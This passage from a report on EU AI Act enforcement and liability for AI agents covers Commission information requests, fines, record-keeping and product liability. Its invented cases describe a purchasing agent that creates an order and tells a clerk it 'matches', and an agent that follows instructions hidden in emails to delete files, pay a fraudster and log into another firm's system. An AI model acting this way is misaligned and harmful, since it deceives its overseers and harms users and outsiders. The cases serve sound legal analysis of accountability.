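Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models received the safety questions, but did not name any recipients. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A company that received no request may therefore have been more cooperative than one that did.

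The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. A law firm's article on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which can't be right, because Euractiv and Borak reported them on 26 August.

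The legal form of these requests is less clear. Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Article 75a uses that term for requests about agents under the AI Office's supervision. A company need not answer such a request, but any answer it gives must be correct. These requests concerned models, however, and Article 91, which governs requests about models, has no category of simple requests. Under that article, the provider "shall supply the information requested". Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen had also said that requests would become mandatory, according to Agence Europe.

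ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply with a request under Article 91 as a ground for a fine in itself. Euractiv describes a two-step process in which the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one and can fine the company if it ignores that too. The Commission may well proceed this way, but the Act doesn't require it to, so a provider would be unwise to assume it can ignore the first request without risking a fine.

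The Commission has not published the answers or any assessment of them. The August questions about protecting and monitoring models would be relevant to the proceedings it was reportedly planning against OpenAI and Anthropic by December, but nobody has shown that the answers prompted that plan.

### Fines and staff

The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the European Commission's *Article 101* page confirms. The effect differs greatly between two invented companies:

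| Model provider | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |
| Large developer | €60 billion | €1.8 billion | €1.8 billion | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum stays at €15 million however small the company is, so a maximum fine would threaten a start-up's survival far more than a large developer's. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and it seems unlikely to fine a small company close to the maximum for a first mistake.

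Article 99 sets the fines for companies that provide or use AI systems. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts rather than the higher. If the Lisbon firm had a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine for most breaches would be €600,000.

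The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies whose agents it supervises, for example until they hand over information it has ordered them to provide. *Article 75c* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) caps these penalties at 5% of average daily income or turnover. The large developer in the table has an average daily turnover of about €164 million, so each day of delay could cost it up to €8.2 million.

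The Office has few people to do this work. A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the evaluation unit. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people in total. A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

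A regulator with a small staff can request documents from a handful of large developers, but it needs other companies' records to reconstruct what thousands of agents did inside them.

### Tracing a false invoice

Suppose that on 10 March 2027 the hotel group's purchasing agent receives an emailed invoice for €48,000 for 80 mattresses that nobody ordered. The sender claims that the general manager ordered them by telephone. The agent finds no order in the group's system, so it creates one and matches the invoice to it. It then requests approval with a one-line summary, "matches order", and a clerk approves the payment after nine seconds. Nobody notices the fraud until auditors count the mattresses on 20 October.

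The table shows who would hold the evidence. The agent is not high-risk, but the notes on high-risk agents show what would change if it were.

| Record | Who holds it | Who must keep it, and for how long | Who may demand it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests | The Californian developer | Its authorised representative in the EU must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model's release | AI Office and national authorities | A test of the model inside this agent; any right for the hotel group to see the results |
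| Reasoning and action logs | The Lisbon firm, and perhaps the developer for a short time | Nobody; for a high-risk agent, the provider and deployer must keep logs under their control for at least six months | The hotel group, if its contract allows; national authorities for a high-risk agent | A general duty to record what the agent read before it acted |
| Tool calls | The Lisbon firm, the bank and the supplier of the order system | The bank must generally keep payment records for five years; nobody must keep the agent's requests | The hotel group for its own payments; financial supervisors | A shared reference that links the agent's request to the tool's response |
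| Permissions | The hotel group and the Lisbon firm | Nobody | Data protection authorities, where access to personal data is at issue | A dated history of changes |
| Human approvals | The hotel group, possibly inside the firm's software | Bookkeeping law may require proof that somebody approved the payment | Auditors and tax authorities | What the clerk saw and how long the clerk looked at it |
| Outcomes | The bank and the hotel group | Both, for several years under banking and bookkeeping law | Auditors, tax authorities and financial supervisors | A duty to tell the Lisbon firm or the developer what happened |

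Outcome records are the easiest to find. Bookkeeping and banking rules required companies to keep them long before anyone used agents. The records show whether the money left, where it went and whether any mattresses arrived, but not why the agent paid.

The logs could show why the agent created an order without evidence that anyone had bought the goods. The Lisbon firm may have deleted them by October without breaching the AI Act. Even if the six-month minimum for high-risk agents had applied, it would have run out on 10 September, 40 days before the auditors found the problem.

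Even if the logs survive, they may not contain a full explanation. The developer may have given the Lisbon firm only a summary of the model's written reasoning, and the reasoning itself may leave out what influenced the model. The text of the email is better evidence, because an investigator can give it to the same version of the agent and see whether the agent creates another order.

The tool calls would show whether the agent found the order or created it. The order system's own record matters because the agent mentioned only a match in its summary. But if the agent used the clerk's login, that record would suggest that the clerk created the order.

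The permissions would show whether the hotel group had allowed the agent to create orders at all. But an administrator who checks them in October sees only the current settings. If the group has tightened them since March, it may be unable to prove what they were on the day of the payment, and the Lisbon firm can claim that the earlier settings were reckless.

The approval record shows who approved the payment, but not whether they really checked it. An entry reading "approved, 14:02, user 7" looks the same whether the clerk opened the invoice or trusted a summary that presented something the agent had made up as a match. The group also needs a record of what the clerk saw on screen and the time between opening the request and approving it.

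The developer's test records could show whether it knew that its model tended to accept unsupported claims in emails. The AI Office could ask for these records, but a €48,000 loss at one hotel group gives it little reason to. The hotel group has no right to see them.

If the Lisbon firm processes personal data on the hotel group's behalf, data protection law requires the firm to give the group the information needed to show that this processing is lawful, and to allow audits. That information could include which emails the agent opened and who received data from them. It is harder to argue that it includes the agent's reasons for accepting a company's invoice.

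Nobody, then, has to keep a complete record of why the agent paid, which is the most important question. The hotel group should settle this in its contract before it needs the evidence. The contract could require a single reference number for each invoice, used in the agent's log, the approval and the payment, and a monthly copy of all records for the group's own archive. This would cost little and make the group less dependent for evidence on a company it may later have to hold responsible.

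The periods for keeping logs and for imposing fines don't match for high-risk agents either. Where the AI Office supervises the agent, it has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it ends. A company can meet the minimum by keeping logs for six months and then have none for the remaining four and a half years.

### How much each kind of proof is worth

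The easiest evidence to get is the provider's own statement. The provider knows its product best and can describe parts that no outsider has seen, but it also chooses what to leave out. The hotel group usually gets a sales brochure, which is weaker evidence than the same words sent to the AI Office in reply to a formal request, because the Commission can fine the provider if that reply is misleading.

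An external evaluation adds evidence from someone who did not build the model. The Code normally requires one for models with systemic risk, but makes exceptions if the model is similar to one whose risks are already known to be acceptable, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The strength of this evidence depends on how much access and time the developer gives the evaluator, so Virkkunen's question about access is a good one. The evaluation also covers only the model, so an evaluator who tests the Californian developer's model for cyberattacks won't find out whether the Lisbon firm lets its agent write its own orders.

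An audit can address that question by comparing what a company claims to do with its records of what it did, for instance whether clerks opened the invoices they approved. The result depends on the sample size. If clerks approved 1% of payments without looking, an auditor who examined 60 randomly chosen approvals would have a 45% chance of including at least one such approval (1 − 0.99^60). The auditor would need about 300 for a 95% chance, and would recognise a bad approval only if the record showed how long the clerk had taken.

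Safety cases approach the problem from the other end. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its author starts with a claim and breaks it down into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that somebody can check. For the purchasing agent, it might look like this:

- Main claim: the agent will not pay for goods that nobody ordered.
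- First supporting claim: the payment program rejects any invoice without a matching order. Evidence: tests of the program.
- Second supporting claim: only staff can create orders. Evidence: a dated copy of the agent's permissions.
- Third supporting claim: a clerk compares every large invoice with its order. Evidence: approval records and the results of planted false invoices.

In the mattress case, the second claim was false. Someone who had to produce the permissions would probably have discovered this before March. The individual tests would not have revealed it, because the payment program worked as designed when it found an order and let the payment through.

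The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writing it wants a favourable conclusion. The company may never think of the claim that turns out to be false. The Code's Model Report already has some features of a safety case, but nobody has to write a comparable document for an ordinary agent.

A short safety case checked by an independent auditor would be most useful to the hotel group. The auditor can use the safety case's argument to identify which records matter, then check whether those records support it. An external evaluation of the model would then be only part of the evidence.

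### What developers and suppliers disclose

Buyers can currently find little public information about how AI agents are tested for safety. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026 by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four of the 30 had a system card for the agent itself rather than its model.

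These counts measure disclosure, and the developers may have run tests that they didn't disclose. The Index also predates the AI Office's enforcement powers, and a developer may since have sent the Office unpublished material. But a hotel group comparing two agents can't use test results that the developers haven't shared with it.

Companies disclose more after an incident, but mainly about their own systems. In *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, Sharma examines a May 2026 attack in which an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages from TanStack, an open-source library. OpenAI disclosed that the attack had affected two employees' devices and that the attacker had taken some credentials from internal code repositories. The company found no evidence that the attacker had compromised customer data or OpenAI's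 published software.

Even if every word of that statement is accurate, it leaves a company that uses OpenAI's products with questions that OpenAI can't answer:

- Did any of the company's own software install one of the 84 malicious versions?
- Did its staff install the macOS updates for which OpenAI had set a deadline of 26 June?
- Which credentials had the company given its agent, and did anyone use them from an unfamiliar location?
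- Did the agent contact any new service or account during those weeks?

The answers are in the company's own installation records, login history and tool calls. OpenAI's finding of "no evidence" also depends on what OpenAI had recorded and searched. Sharma argues that a deployer must document what happened in its own environment because it uses the system under its own authority. He does not claim that every attack on a supplier is a serious incident under the AI Act. The argument is persuasive, and it holds even for agents that the Act barely regulates, because the hotel group's insurer or bank may ask the same questions.

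### Confidentiality and the case against logging everything

Recording every step in full would be technically easy. If the hotel group's agent carries out 6,000 actions a day and each complete record is 20 kilobytes, a year's log is about 44 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The main objections to full recording concern the people and companies whose information would be in the log.

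The purchasing agent's log would contain suppliers' bank details, data on how fast clerks work and perhaps a chambermaid's sick note sent to the wrong mailbox. Article 2(7) of the AI Act (in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text) leaves EU data protection law in force, so the hotel group may keep personal data only for as long as it needs it. A complete log would also attract thieves, because it shows which suppliers the group pays and which messages the agent accepts as genuine.

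Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. Detailed results of successful attacks could help other attackers, and an agent's instructions may contain much of what makes a firm's product valuable. The Commission's procedural rules handle this problem reasonably well. A company under investigation can let a small number of named outside lawyers and experts see unredacted documents that its own employees may not see. Confidentiality can therefore justify limiting who reads a record, but not destroying it.

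The Lisbon firm and the hotel group could adopt a similar arrangement by contract. After a loss, an independent expert would read the full logs and answer agreed questions, such as whether the agent had created the order itself. The hotel group would get its answers without seeing the firm's instructions or other customers' data.

Retention can also vary with the risk. The group could keep a short record of every action for several years, with the time, tool, amount, recipient, software version and approver. It would keep the full text for two years for payments to new accounts, large sums and orders the agent creates, and delete the full text of routine actions after a few weeks. If the higher-risk actions made up 4% of the total, the group would keep the full text of about 240 actions a day and delete that of the other 5,760. The mattress email would then still have been there when the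 auditors came in October.

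## Paying for damage an agent causes

If an authority fines the Lisbon firm, the hotel group in Ghent does not get its €38,000 back. The AI Act sets duties and public fines but gives the victims of a breach no right to compensation, so they must rely on other laws. Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. Victims can also claim under national fault-based liability rules or for breach of contract.

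Only product liability has new EU-wide rules. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law.

### Agents as products

The Directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, so the Lisbon firm is liable for defects in the agents it sells. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on another firm's agent or develops an agent for its own use.

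The language model inside the agent is probably a component, a term that covers intangible items built into or connected to a product. If a defective model makes the agent defective, the Californian developer is liable alongside the Lisbon firm, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or the firm's instructions. For example, it might argue that the firm let the model delete files without asking anyone.

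Because the developer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised EU representative are liable too. A representative may be a small office with few assets. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that the German parliament has asked the government to consider compulsory liability insurance for representatives.

A tool can also be a component if the agent needs it for one of its functions and it is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer does not control a tool merely by making the connection possible or recommending a brand. The Lisbon firm is therefore responsible for a translation service that it supplies with the agent, but probably not for one that a customer connects. If the agent finds the service itself, the customer could argue that the firm authorised the connection by designing the agent to choose its own tools.

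Deployers are not on the list of liable companies. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Developers who release open-source software outside commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for defects in that software.

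**Defects that appear after sale.** A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which is the product's whole life if the manufacturer runs the agent on its own servers. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The Lisbon firm could not defend itself by showing that its agent had learned the harmful behaviour from a customer's emails.

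### Which products, and in which countries

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. The original text applied them to products released "after 9 December" and kept the 1985 law only for products released before that date, so neither law covered products released on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". Some law firms still give the uncorrected date.

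An agent released in November 2026 stays under the old law, even if it causes damage in 2029. Under Recital 58, a later update creates a new product only if it amounts to a substantial modification, so Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* goes too far in stating that any later "substantial modification or update" may bring an older product under the new rules. Where product safety rules set no test of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Replacing an agent's model might meet this test, but correcting a spelling mistake in its menus would not.

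People can claim for ten years after a product's release, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The old and new rules should therefore operate side by side for about a decade, according to DLA Piper's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

A directive also needs national laws to give it effect. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three member states that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Some states have moved since:

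| Member state | Position |
|---|---|
| Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania | Finished by August |
| Germany | Law published on 27 October |
| Sweden | Parliamentary committee backed a law starting on 1 January 2027, after the deadline |
| Bulgaria | Draft put out for public consultation |
| Austria | Consultation ended on 12 November; no government bill by 4 December |
| Ireland | No draft published by 4 December, though the government said it would meet the deadline |
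| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known public progress in August |

The Swedish date comes from Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), the Bulgarian consultation from 24 Chasa's *Обезщетение ще има и за дефектен софтуер, ако ни навреди*, and the Irish position from Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria's government had yet to send parliament a bill five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Januschewsky, who builds software, thinks the new liability matters more to small firms like his than the AI Act does.

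At least four states had therefore finished by early December. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), posted on 3 November, counts only Hungary and Croatia. In a country without a new law, an injured person cannot rely directly on the Directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to sue the state for the delay.

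National laws may not set a higher or lower level of protection, with a few exceptions. One concerns the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence. The defence would not help developers much when hidden instructions cause the damage, because they have known about prompt injection for years. It does not cover a known defect, even if nobody knows how to fix it.

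### Getting the evidence

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Claimants who cannot see how an agent works inside would often be unable to do this without help. Once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form that a non-specialist can understand.

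If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption in three other situations:

- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.
- Proof is excessively difficult despite the disclosure, for example because it would require the claimant to explain how an AI system works, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

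The court can also presume that the defect caused the damage, and the manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A claimant with a damaged photo archive would probably rely on obvious malfunction, since no user expects an agent asked to sort photos to empty the folder.

Disclosure covers only evidence that still exists, and the Lisbon firm may lawfully have deleted the agent's logs before the claimant goes to court. Recital 46 extends the presumption to products that lack a logging function, but only if the law required one.

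A company that the claimant has not sued may also hold the evidence. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. According to A&O Shearman, Germany's new act allows a court to order software suppliers, service providers and market surveillance authorities to disclose evidence in cases to which they are not parties. A third party that disobeys may face penalties, but the court does not presume that the manufacturer's product was defective.

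The German parliament added this rule after experts disagreed about disclosure at a hearing in April, which Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) summarises. Felix Methmann of the consumer federation wanted people to be able to obtain evidence before suing. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, saw little need for this because he expected manufacturers to hand over evidence voluntarily if it would deter a hopeless lawsuit.

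Wagner's argument works best for manufacturers whose evidence supports them. A firm whose logs show that it was at fault lacks the incentive Wagner describes, and few people will risk court costs over a €900 loss to find out what the logs contain. A collective action is more realistic, because if the same fault cost 8,000 people €900 each, their combined claim would be €7.2 million.

### Three claims from one failure

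Suppose the Lisbon firm launches an agent for homes and small offices in March 2027. An update in May makes the agent far more likely to follow instructions it finds in emails. A fraudster notices and emails instructions to thousands of addresses.

In Leipzig, the agent deletes a retired teacher's family photos. A specialist recovers most of them for €900. In Lyon, the agent pays €2,400 from a student's bank account to the fraudster. A travel agency in Bruges uses the same agent, which finds a password in the agency's mailbox, logs in to the order system of a printing company in Turin and corrupts its files. The company spends €60,000 on repairs.

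| Claimant | Loss | Under the Directive | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | €900 to recover private photos | Should succeed | Contract with the Lisbon firm |
| Student | €2,400 in money | Fails: purely financial loss | Contract; refund from the bank; fault-based law |
| Printing company | €60,000 in repairs to business systems | Fails: only natural persons can claim | Fault-based law; any contract with the travel agency |

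**The teacher** has a good claim because the Directive covers the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes, including the cost of restoring it. The Directive sets no minimum amount, whereas the old law excluded the first €500 of property damage. The fraudster's part in the loss does not reduce what the firm owes. The teacher's compensation could be lower if she was negligent, for instance by ignoring a security update.

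If she had a free backup, she would have no material loss to claim for. If the folder also held worksheets for paid lessons, she could not recover the cost of restoring those, even if she sometimes used them at home. The rule for physical property is more generous and covers a laptop used for both work and private life. National law determines whether she could be compensated for the sentimental value of photos that nobody could recover, and German law would probably give her nothing for it.

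The student lost more than the teacher but has no claim under the Directive, because Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury, damaged property or destroyed data. If the agent had deleted the only copy of the key to his €2,400 in cryptocurrency, he could argue that his loss resulted from destroyed data. The difference is hard to justify, since the agent would have made the same kind of mistake and cost him the same amount.

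He could claim that the Lisbon firm broke its contract by supplying an agent that was less secure than a consumer could reasonably expect. EU law on digital services gives him remedies such as a price reduction, but leaves damages mostly to national law. His bank must generally refund payments he did not authorise. The bank could argue that he authorised the agent to pay, and he could reply that this authorisation did not extend to following strangers' instructions.

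He could also bring a fault-based claim against the Californian developer, with whom he has no contract. His chances would depend partly on which country's law applies. French law can compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while the main German provision on negligence generally does not.

The printing company cannot use the Directive because it is not a natural person. Even a self-employed printer could recover little under it, because it excludes business data and property used only for work. The company has no contract with the Lisbon firm, so it would have to prove that the firm, the developer or the travel agency was at fault. It may also face data protection claims from its own customers if the agent exposed their personal data.

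The Directive would cover €900, or about 1.4%, of the €63,300 that these victims lost. The amounts are invented, but agents that pay bills and log in to business systems will often cause the kinds of loss that the Directive excludes. It excludes the hotel group's €38,000 both because the group is a company and because it lost only money.

### What reasonable care might require

Few court decisions yet show how careful the provider or user of an AI agent must be, so judges will have to apply general principles. The *Principles of European Tort Law*, a non-binding text that a group of legal scholars published in 2005, lists the usual considerations, including the value of what is at stake, how dangerous the activity is, how foreseeable the damage was, the expertise expected of the person, and the availability and cost of precautions.

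Suppose the Lisbon firm has 5,000 business customers for its purchasing agent, and each year one in 250 loses an average of €20,000 to a diverted payment. That is 20 losses totalling €400,000. European courts do not decide such cases by formula, but if a list of approved accounts would prevent most of these losses and cost the firm €60,000 a year, a court could easily find that leaving it out was careless.

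The firm might argue that nobody knows how to make a language model ignore every hidden instruction. That is a good answer to a claim that the firm should have used a better model, but it does not explain why the firm let the model's output reach the bank unchecked.

A court would expect less technical knowledge from the hotel group, but could still ask about the permissions it gave the agent. If the group adds 30 supplier accounts a year and confirms each one with a ten-minute phone call, the calls take a clerk five hours a year. If the group skipped them, the court might reduce its claim against the Lisbon firm. If the court attributed 40% of the loss to the group, the group would recover €22,800 of its €38,000.

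The printing company's claim against the travel agency is less certain. The agency stored another company's password in a mailbox that its agent could read, which looks careless. But a small agency may reasonably have assumed that an office agent on general sale would not break into a supplier's system.

Employers are generally liable for damage their staff cause at work, but the rules that make them liable were written for human staff. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended that a company using autonomous technology in place of a human assistant should be liable for the technology as it would be for the assistant. National courts have not generally adopted this approach. If they did, the printing company would not need to show that anyone at the travel agency had been careless, though it might still have to show that the agent's conduct fell below the standard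 expected of an employee.

### Breach of the AI Act or the Code as evidence

A breach of the AI Act will usually help a claimant, but national law determines how much. In Germany, breaking a statute meant to protect people like the claimant can itself be a ground for liability, even for purely financial loss. Courts would first have to decide which of the Act's duties are meant to protect individuals. The duty to have a person oversee a recruitment agent probably is, but the duty to send technical documentation to the AI Office is less likely to qualify.

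Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches the Act's safety requirements. But the purchasing agent is not high-risk, so a claimant would have few breaches to cite.

Italy has gone further than the Directive. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes Legislative Decree 160/2026, which has been in force since 30 September and applies to contractual and non-contractual claims for damage from the use of an AI system. A court can order the opposing party or a third party to disclose logs, risk management documents and information on human oversight. If the opposing party refuses without good reason to produce documents that the AI Act requires, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. A third party that refuses faces a penalty of €1,500 to €10,000.

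When a claim involves a breach of the AI Act, Italian courts presume that the breach caused the damage unless the defendant proves otherwise. Complying with the Act does not rule out liability, even if the compliance is certified. The claimant can sue the defendant's insurer directly, up to the limits of the policy, and the defendant must say within 30 days whether it is insured.

These rules would help the printing company in Turin more than anything in the Directive would. It could ask for the Lisbon firm's logs and the developer's records, although a large developer may accept a €10,000 penalty rather than hand over sensitive documents. The company would still have to prove fault, because the decree does not introduce strict liability.

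Breaking a commitment in the Code of Practice is weaker evidence, since the Code is voluntary. A court could still treat the Code as a description of what careful developers do, and a signatory would struggle to argue that a measure it had promised to take was unreasonable. A court could also apply that description to a developer that never signed, although the developer could show that it used a different method. A failure to test the model for cyberattacks might matter to the printing company but would have little bearing on the teacher's photos.

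### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts would also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's behaviour if the claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty of care, that this had probably influenced what the system did, and that the system's output or failure had caused the damage.

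The proposal covered companies as well as consumers, and any type of damage that national law recognises, so the student and the printing company could both have used it. It would have made their claims somewhat easier, but they would still have had to prove fault. Because the agent is not high-risk, the disclosure rule would not have applied, and the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

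The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of 2025 and links the decision to a wider debate about over-regulation that followed the United States' turn towards deregulation. Some critics had also thought the proposal unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive. That objection is weak, because the Product Liability Directive does not help two of the victims in the three claims. Italy's decree now offers much of what the proposal would have provided, but only where Italian rules apply.

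### Who should pay

Scholars disagree about which company should bear the loss when an agent causes harm. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would place much of it on the model developer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues for strict liability for developers of advanced AI, and for punitive damages that reflect the risk of disasters too large for any company to pay for. He worries that a developer has too little reason to prevent a harm that would bankrupt it anyway. His argument is strong when a model can break into thousands of systems, but less convincing for a diverted invoice, where the developer did not know that its model could reach a bank account.

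Wagner has argued that liability should fall mainly on the manufacturer. The user of an autonomous system decides when to switch it on, but the manufacturer determines how it behaves, so only the manufacturer can make it safer. Applied to agents, this reasoning would place liability mainly on the Lisbon firm, which chose the model, wrote the instructions and could have limited the payments. The Directive largely follows this approach for the damage it covers.

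The Commission's 2019 expert group favoured strict liability for operators of certain dangerous technologies, especially those used in public spaces. It would hold liable either the person who decides to use the technology or the company that continuously provides its essential support, whichever has more control. The European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI in 2020. A deployer is easier to find than a developer and profits from the agent's work. But a deployer such as a hotel group may control little more than the agent's permissions, so under the expert group's test the liable operator might well be the firm running the agent on its servers.

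To keep claims simple, Andrea Bertolini recommended in a 2020 study for the European Parliament that victims claim against a single party, normally the one best placed to manage the risk and insure against it. That party would pay the victim and could then recover money from the others.

Bertolini's approach, in which the injured party claims first against the agent provider, seems best for outsiders such as the printing company. The printing company cannot tell from its damaged files whether a weak model, a careless update or a stored password caused the damage. The Lisbon firm that provides the agent can find out more easily, and it has contracts with both the developer and the travel agency. Its insurance would cost more, and so would the agent, but the agent's price would better reflect what its mistakes cost other people.

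### California and a dispute over shopping agents

In the United States, state law governs most claims for damage. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the printing company sued in California, neither the Lisbon firm nor the travel agency could avoid liability by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

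The law does not make the defendants automatically liable. The printing company would still have to prove its case, and the defendants could argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they did not cause it or that someone else was at fault. A company might therefore use much the same facts to argue that it could not have foreseen what its agent would do. Courts will have to decide when that argument amounts to the forbidden defence.

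One of the first large US lawsuits over an agent's actions concerns access rather than damage. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser logged in to customers' Amazon accounts and shopped for them. Perplexity argued that the agent had the customers' permission. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that Perplexity probably also needed Amazon's permission and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Perplexity appealed.

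The dispute is relevant to the printing company because, like Amazon, it had given access to a customer and not to the customer's agent. A preliminary ruling does not settle the law, and an agent that buys batteries for its user is very different from one that corrupts files. But Amazon chose to sue the company that supplied the agent rather than the customers who told it to shop.

### Clauses that move the loss to the customer

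Suppliers can use contracts to shift losses to their customers. A typical software contract limits the supplier's liability to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If the hotel group pays €500 a month for its purchasing agent, such a clause would limit its claim to €6,000 and leave it with €32,000 of the loss. Other clauses make the customer responsible for everything the agent does with the customer's credentials, or require the customer to reimburse the supplier if an outsider sues.

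Under Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive, these clauses cannot reduce what a liable company owes an injured person, so they don't affect the teacher's claim for her photos. The student has no claim under the Directive, but EU law on unfair terms may free him from a clause that inappropriately limits his rights when the agent fails to work as promised.

Businesses have less protection. Under national law, courts often cannot enforce a clause that excludes liability for deliberate harm or gross negligence, and in some countries, including Germany, they also review standard terms between companies. The hotel group could then recover the whole €38,000, rather than €6,000, if the Lisbon firm was grossly negligent. If the firm knew from earlier customers about the attacks and did nothing, the group would have a reasonable argument that it was.

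A limit on liability also binds only the companies that agreed to it. The printing company never signed the Lisbon firm's terms, so it can claim its full €60,000 from anyone whose fault it can prove. If the Lisbon firm pays, it may demand the money from the travel agency under a reimbursement clause. A small agency could end up paying for a faulty update it could not refuse, unless a court strikes out the clause.

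Contracts between suppliers can shift the loss too. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can agree not to recover the cost of a claim from a small software company whose component it builds into its product. The Californian developer is too big to use this rule, but it may have limited its liability to the Lisbon firm under ordinary contract law. The firm could then pay the teacher and thousands of others in full and recover very little from the developer whose model failed.

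Before signing, the hotel group should compare the liability limit with the most its agent could lose in a day. If the agent can spend €10,000 before anyone checks and the supplier will pay no more than €6,000, the group can negotiate a higher limit, buy insurance or reduce the agent's daily allowance. Only reducing the allowance doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

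## Comparing voluntary codes and laws outside the EU

The Californian developer in the Ghent example must also follow its state's law, and it has probably made several voluntary safety promises. Both affect European buyers because they influence how the developer tests and protects a model before the Lisbon firm builds on it. Most of these rules and promises concern catastrophes that a very capable model could cause. Singapore has instead issued guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

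### The voluntary instruments

**The Seoul commitments.** In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks that year. At least seven of the Seoul signatories later signed the whole EU Code.

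The G7 countries published the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its eleven actions cover a system's whole lifecycle, and it asks developers to consider how systems interact and use tools, including tools that control physical equipment. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Companies answer a standard questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

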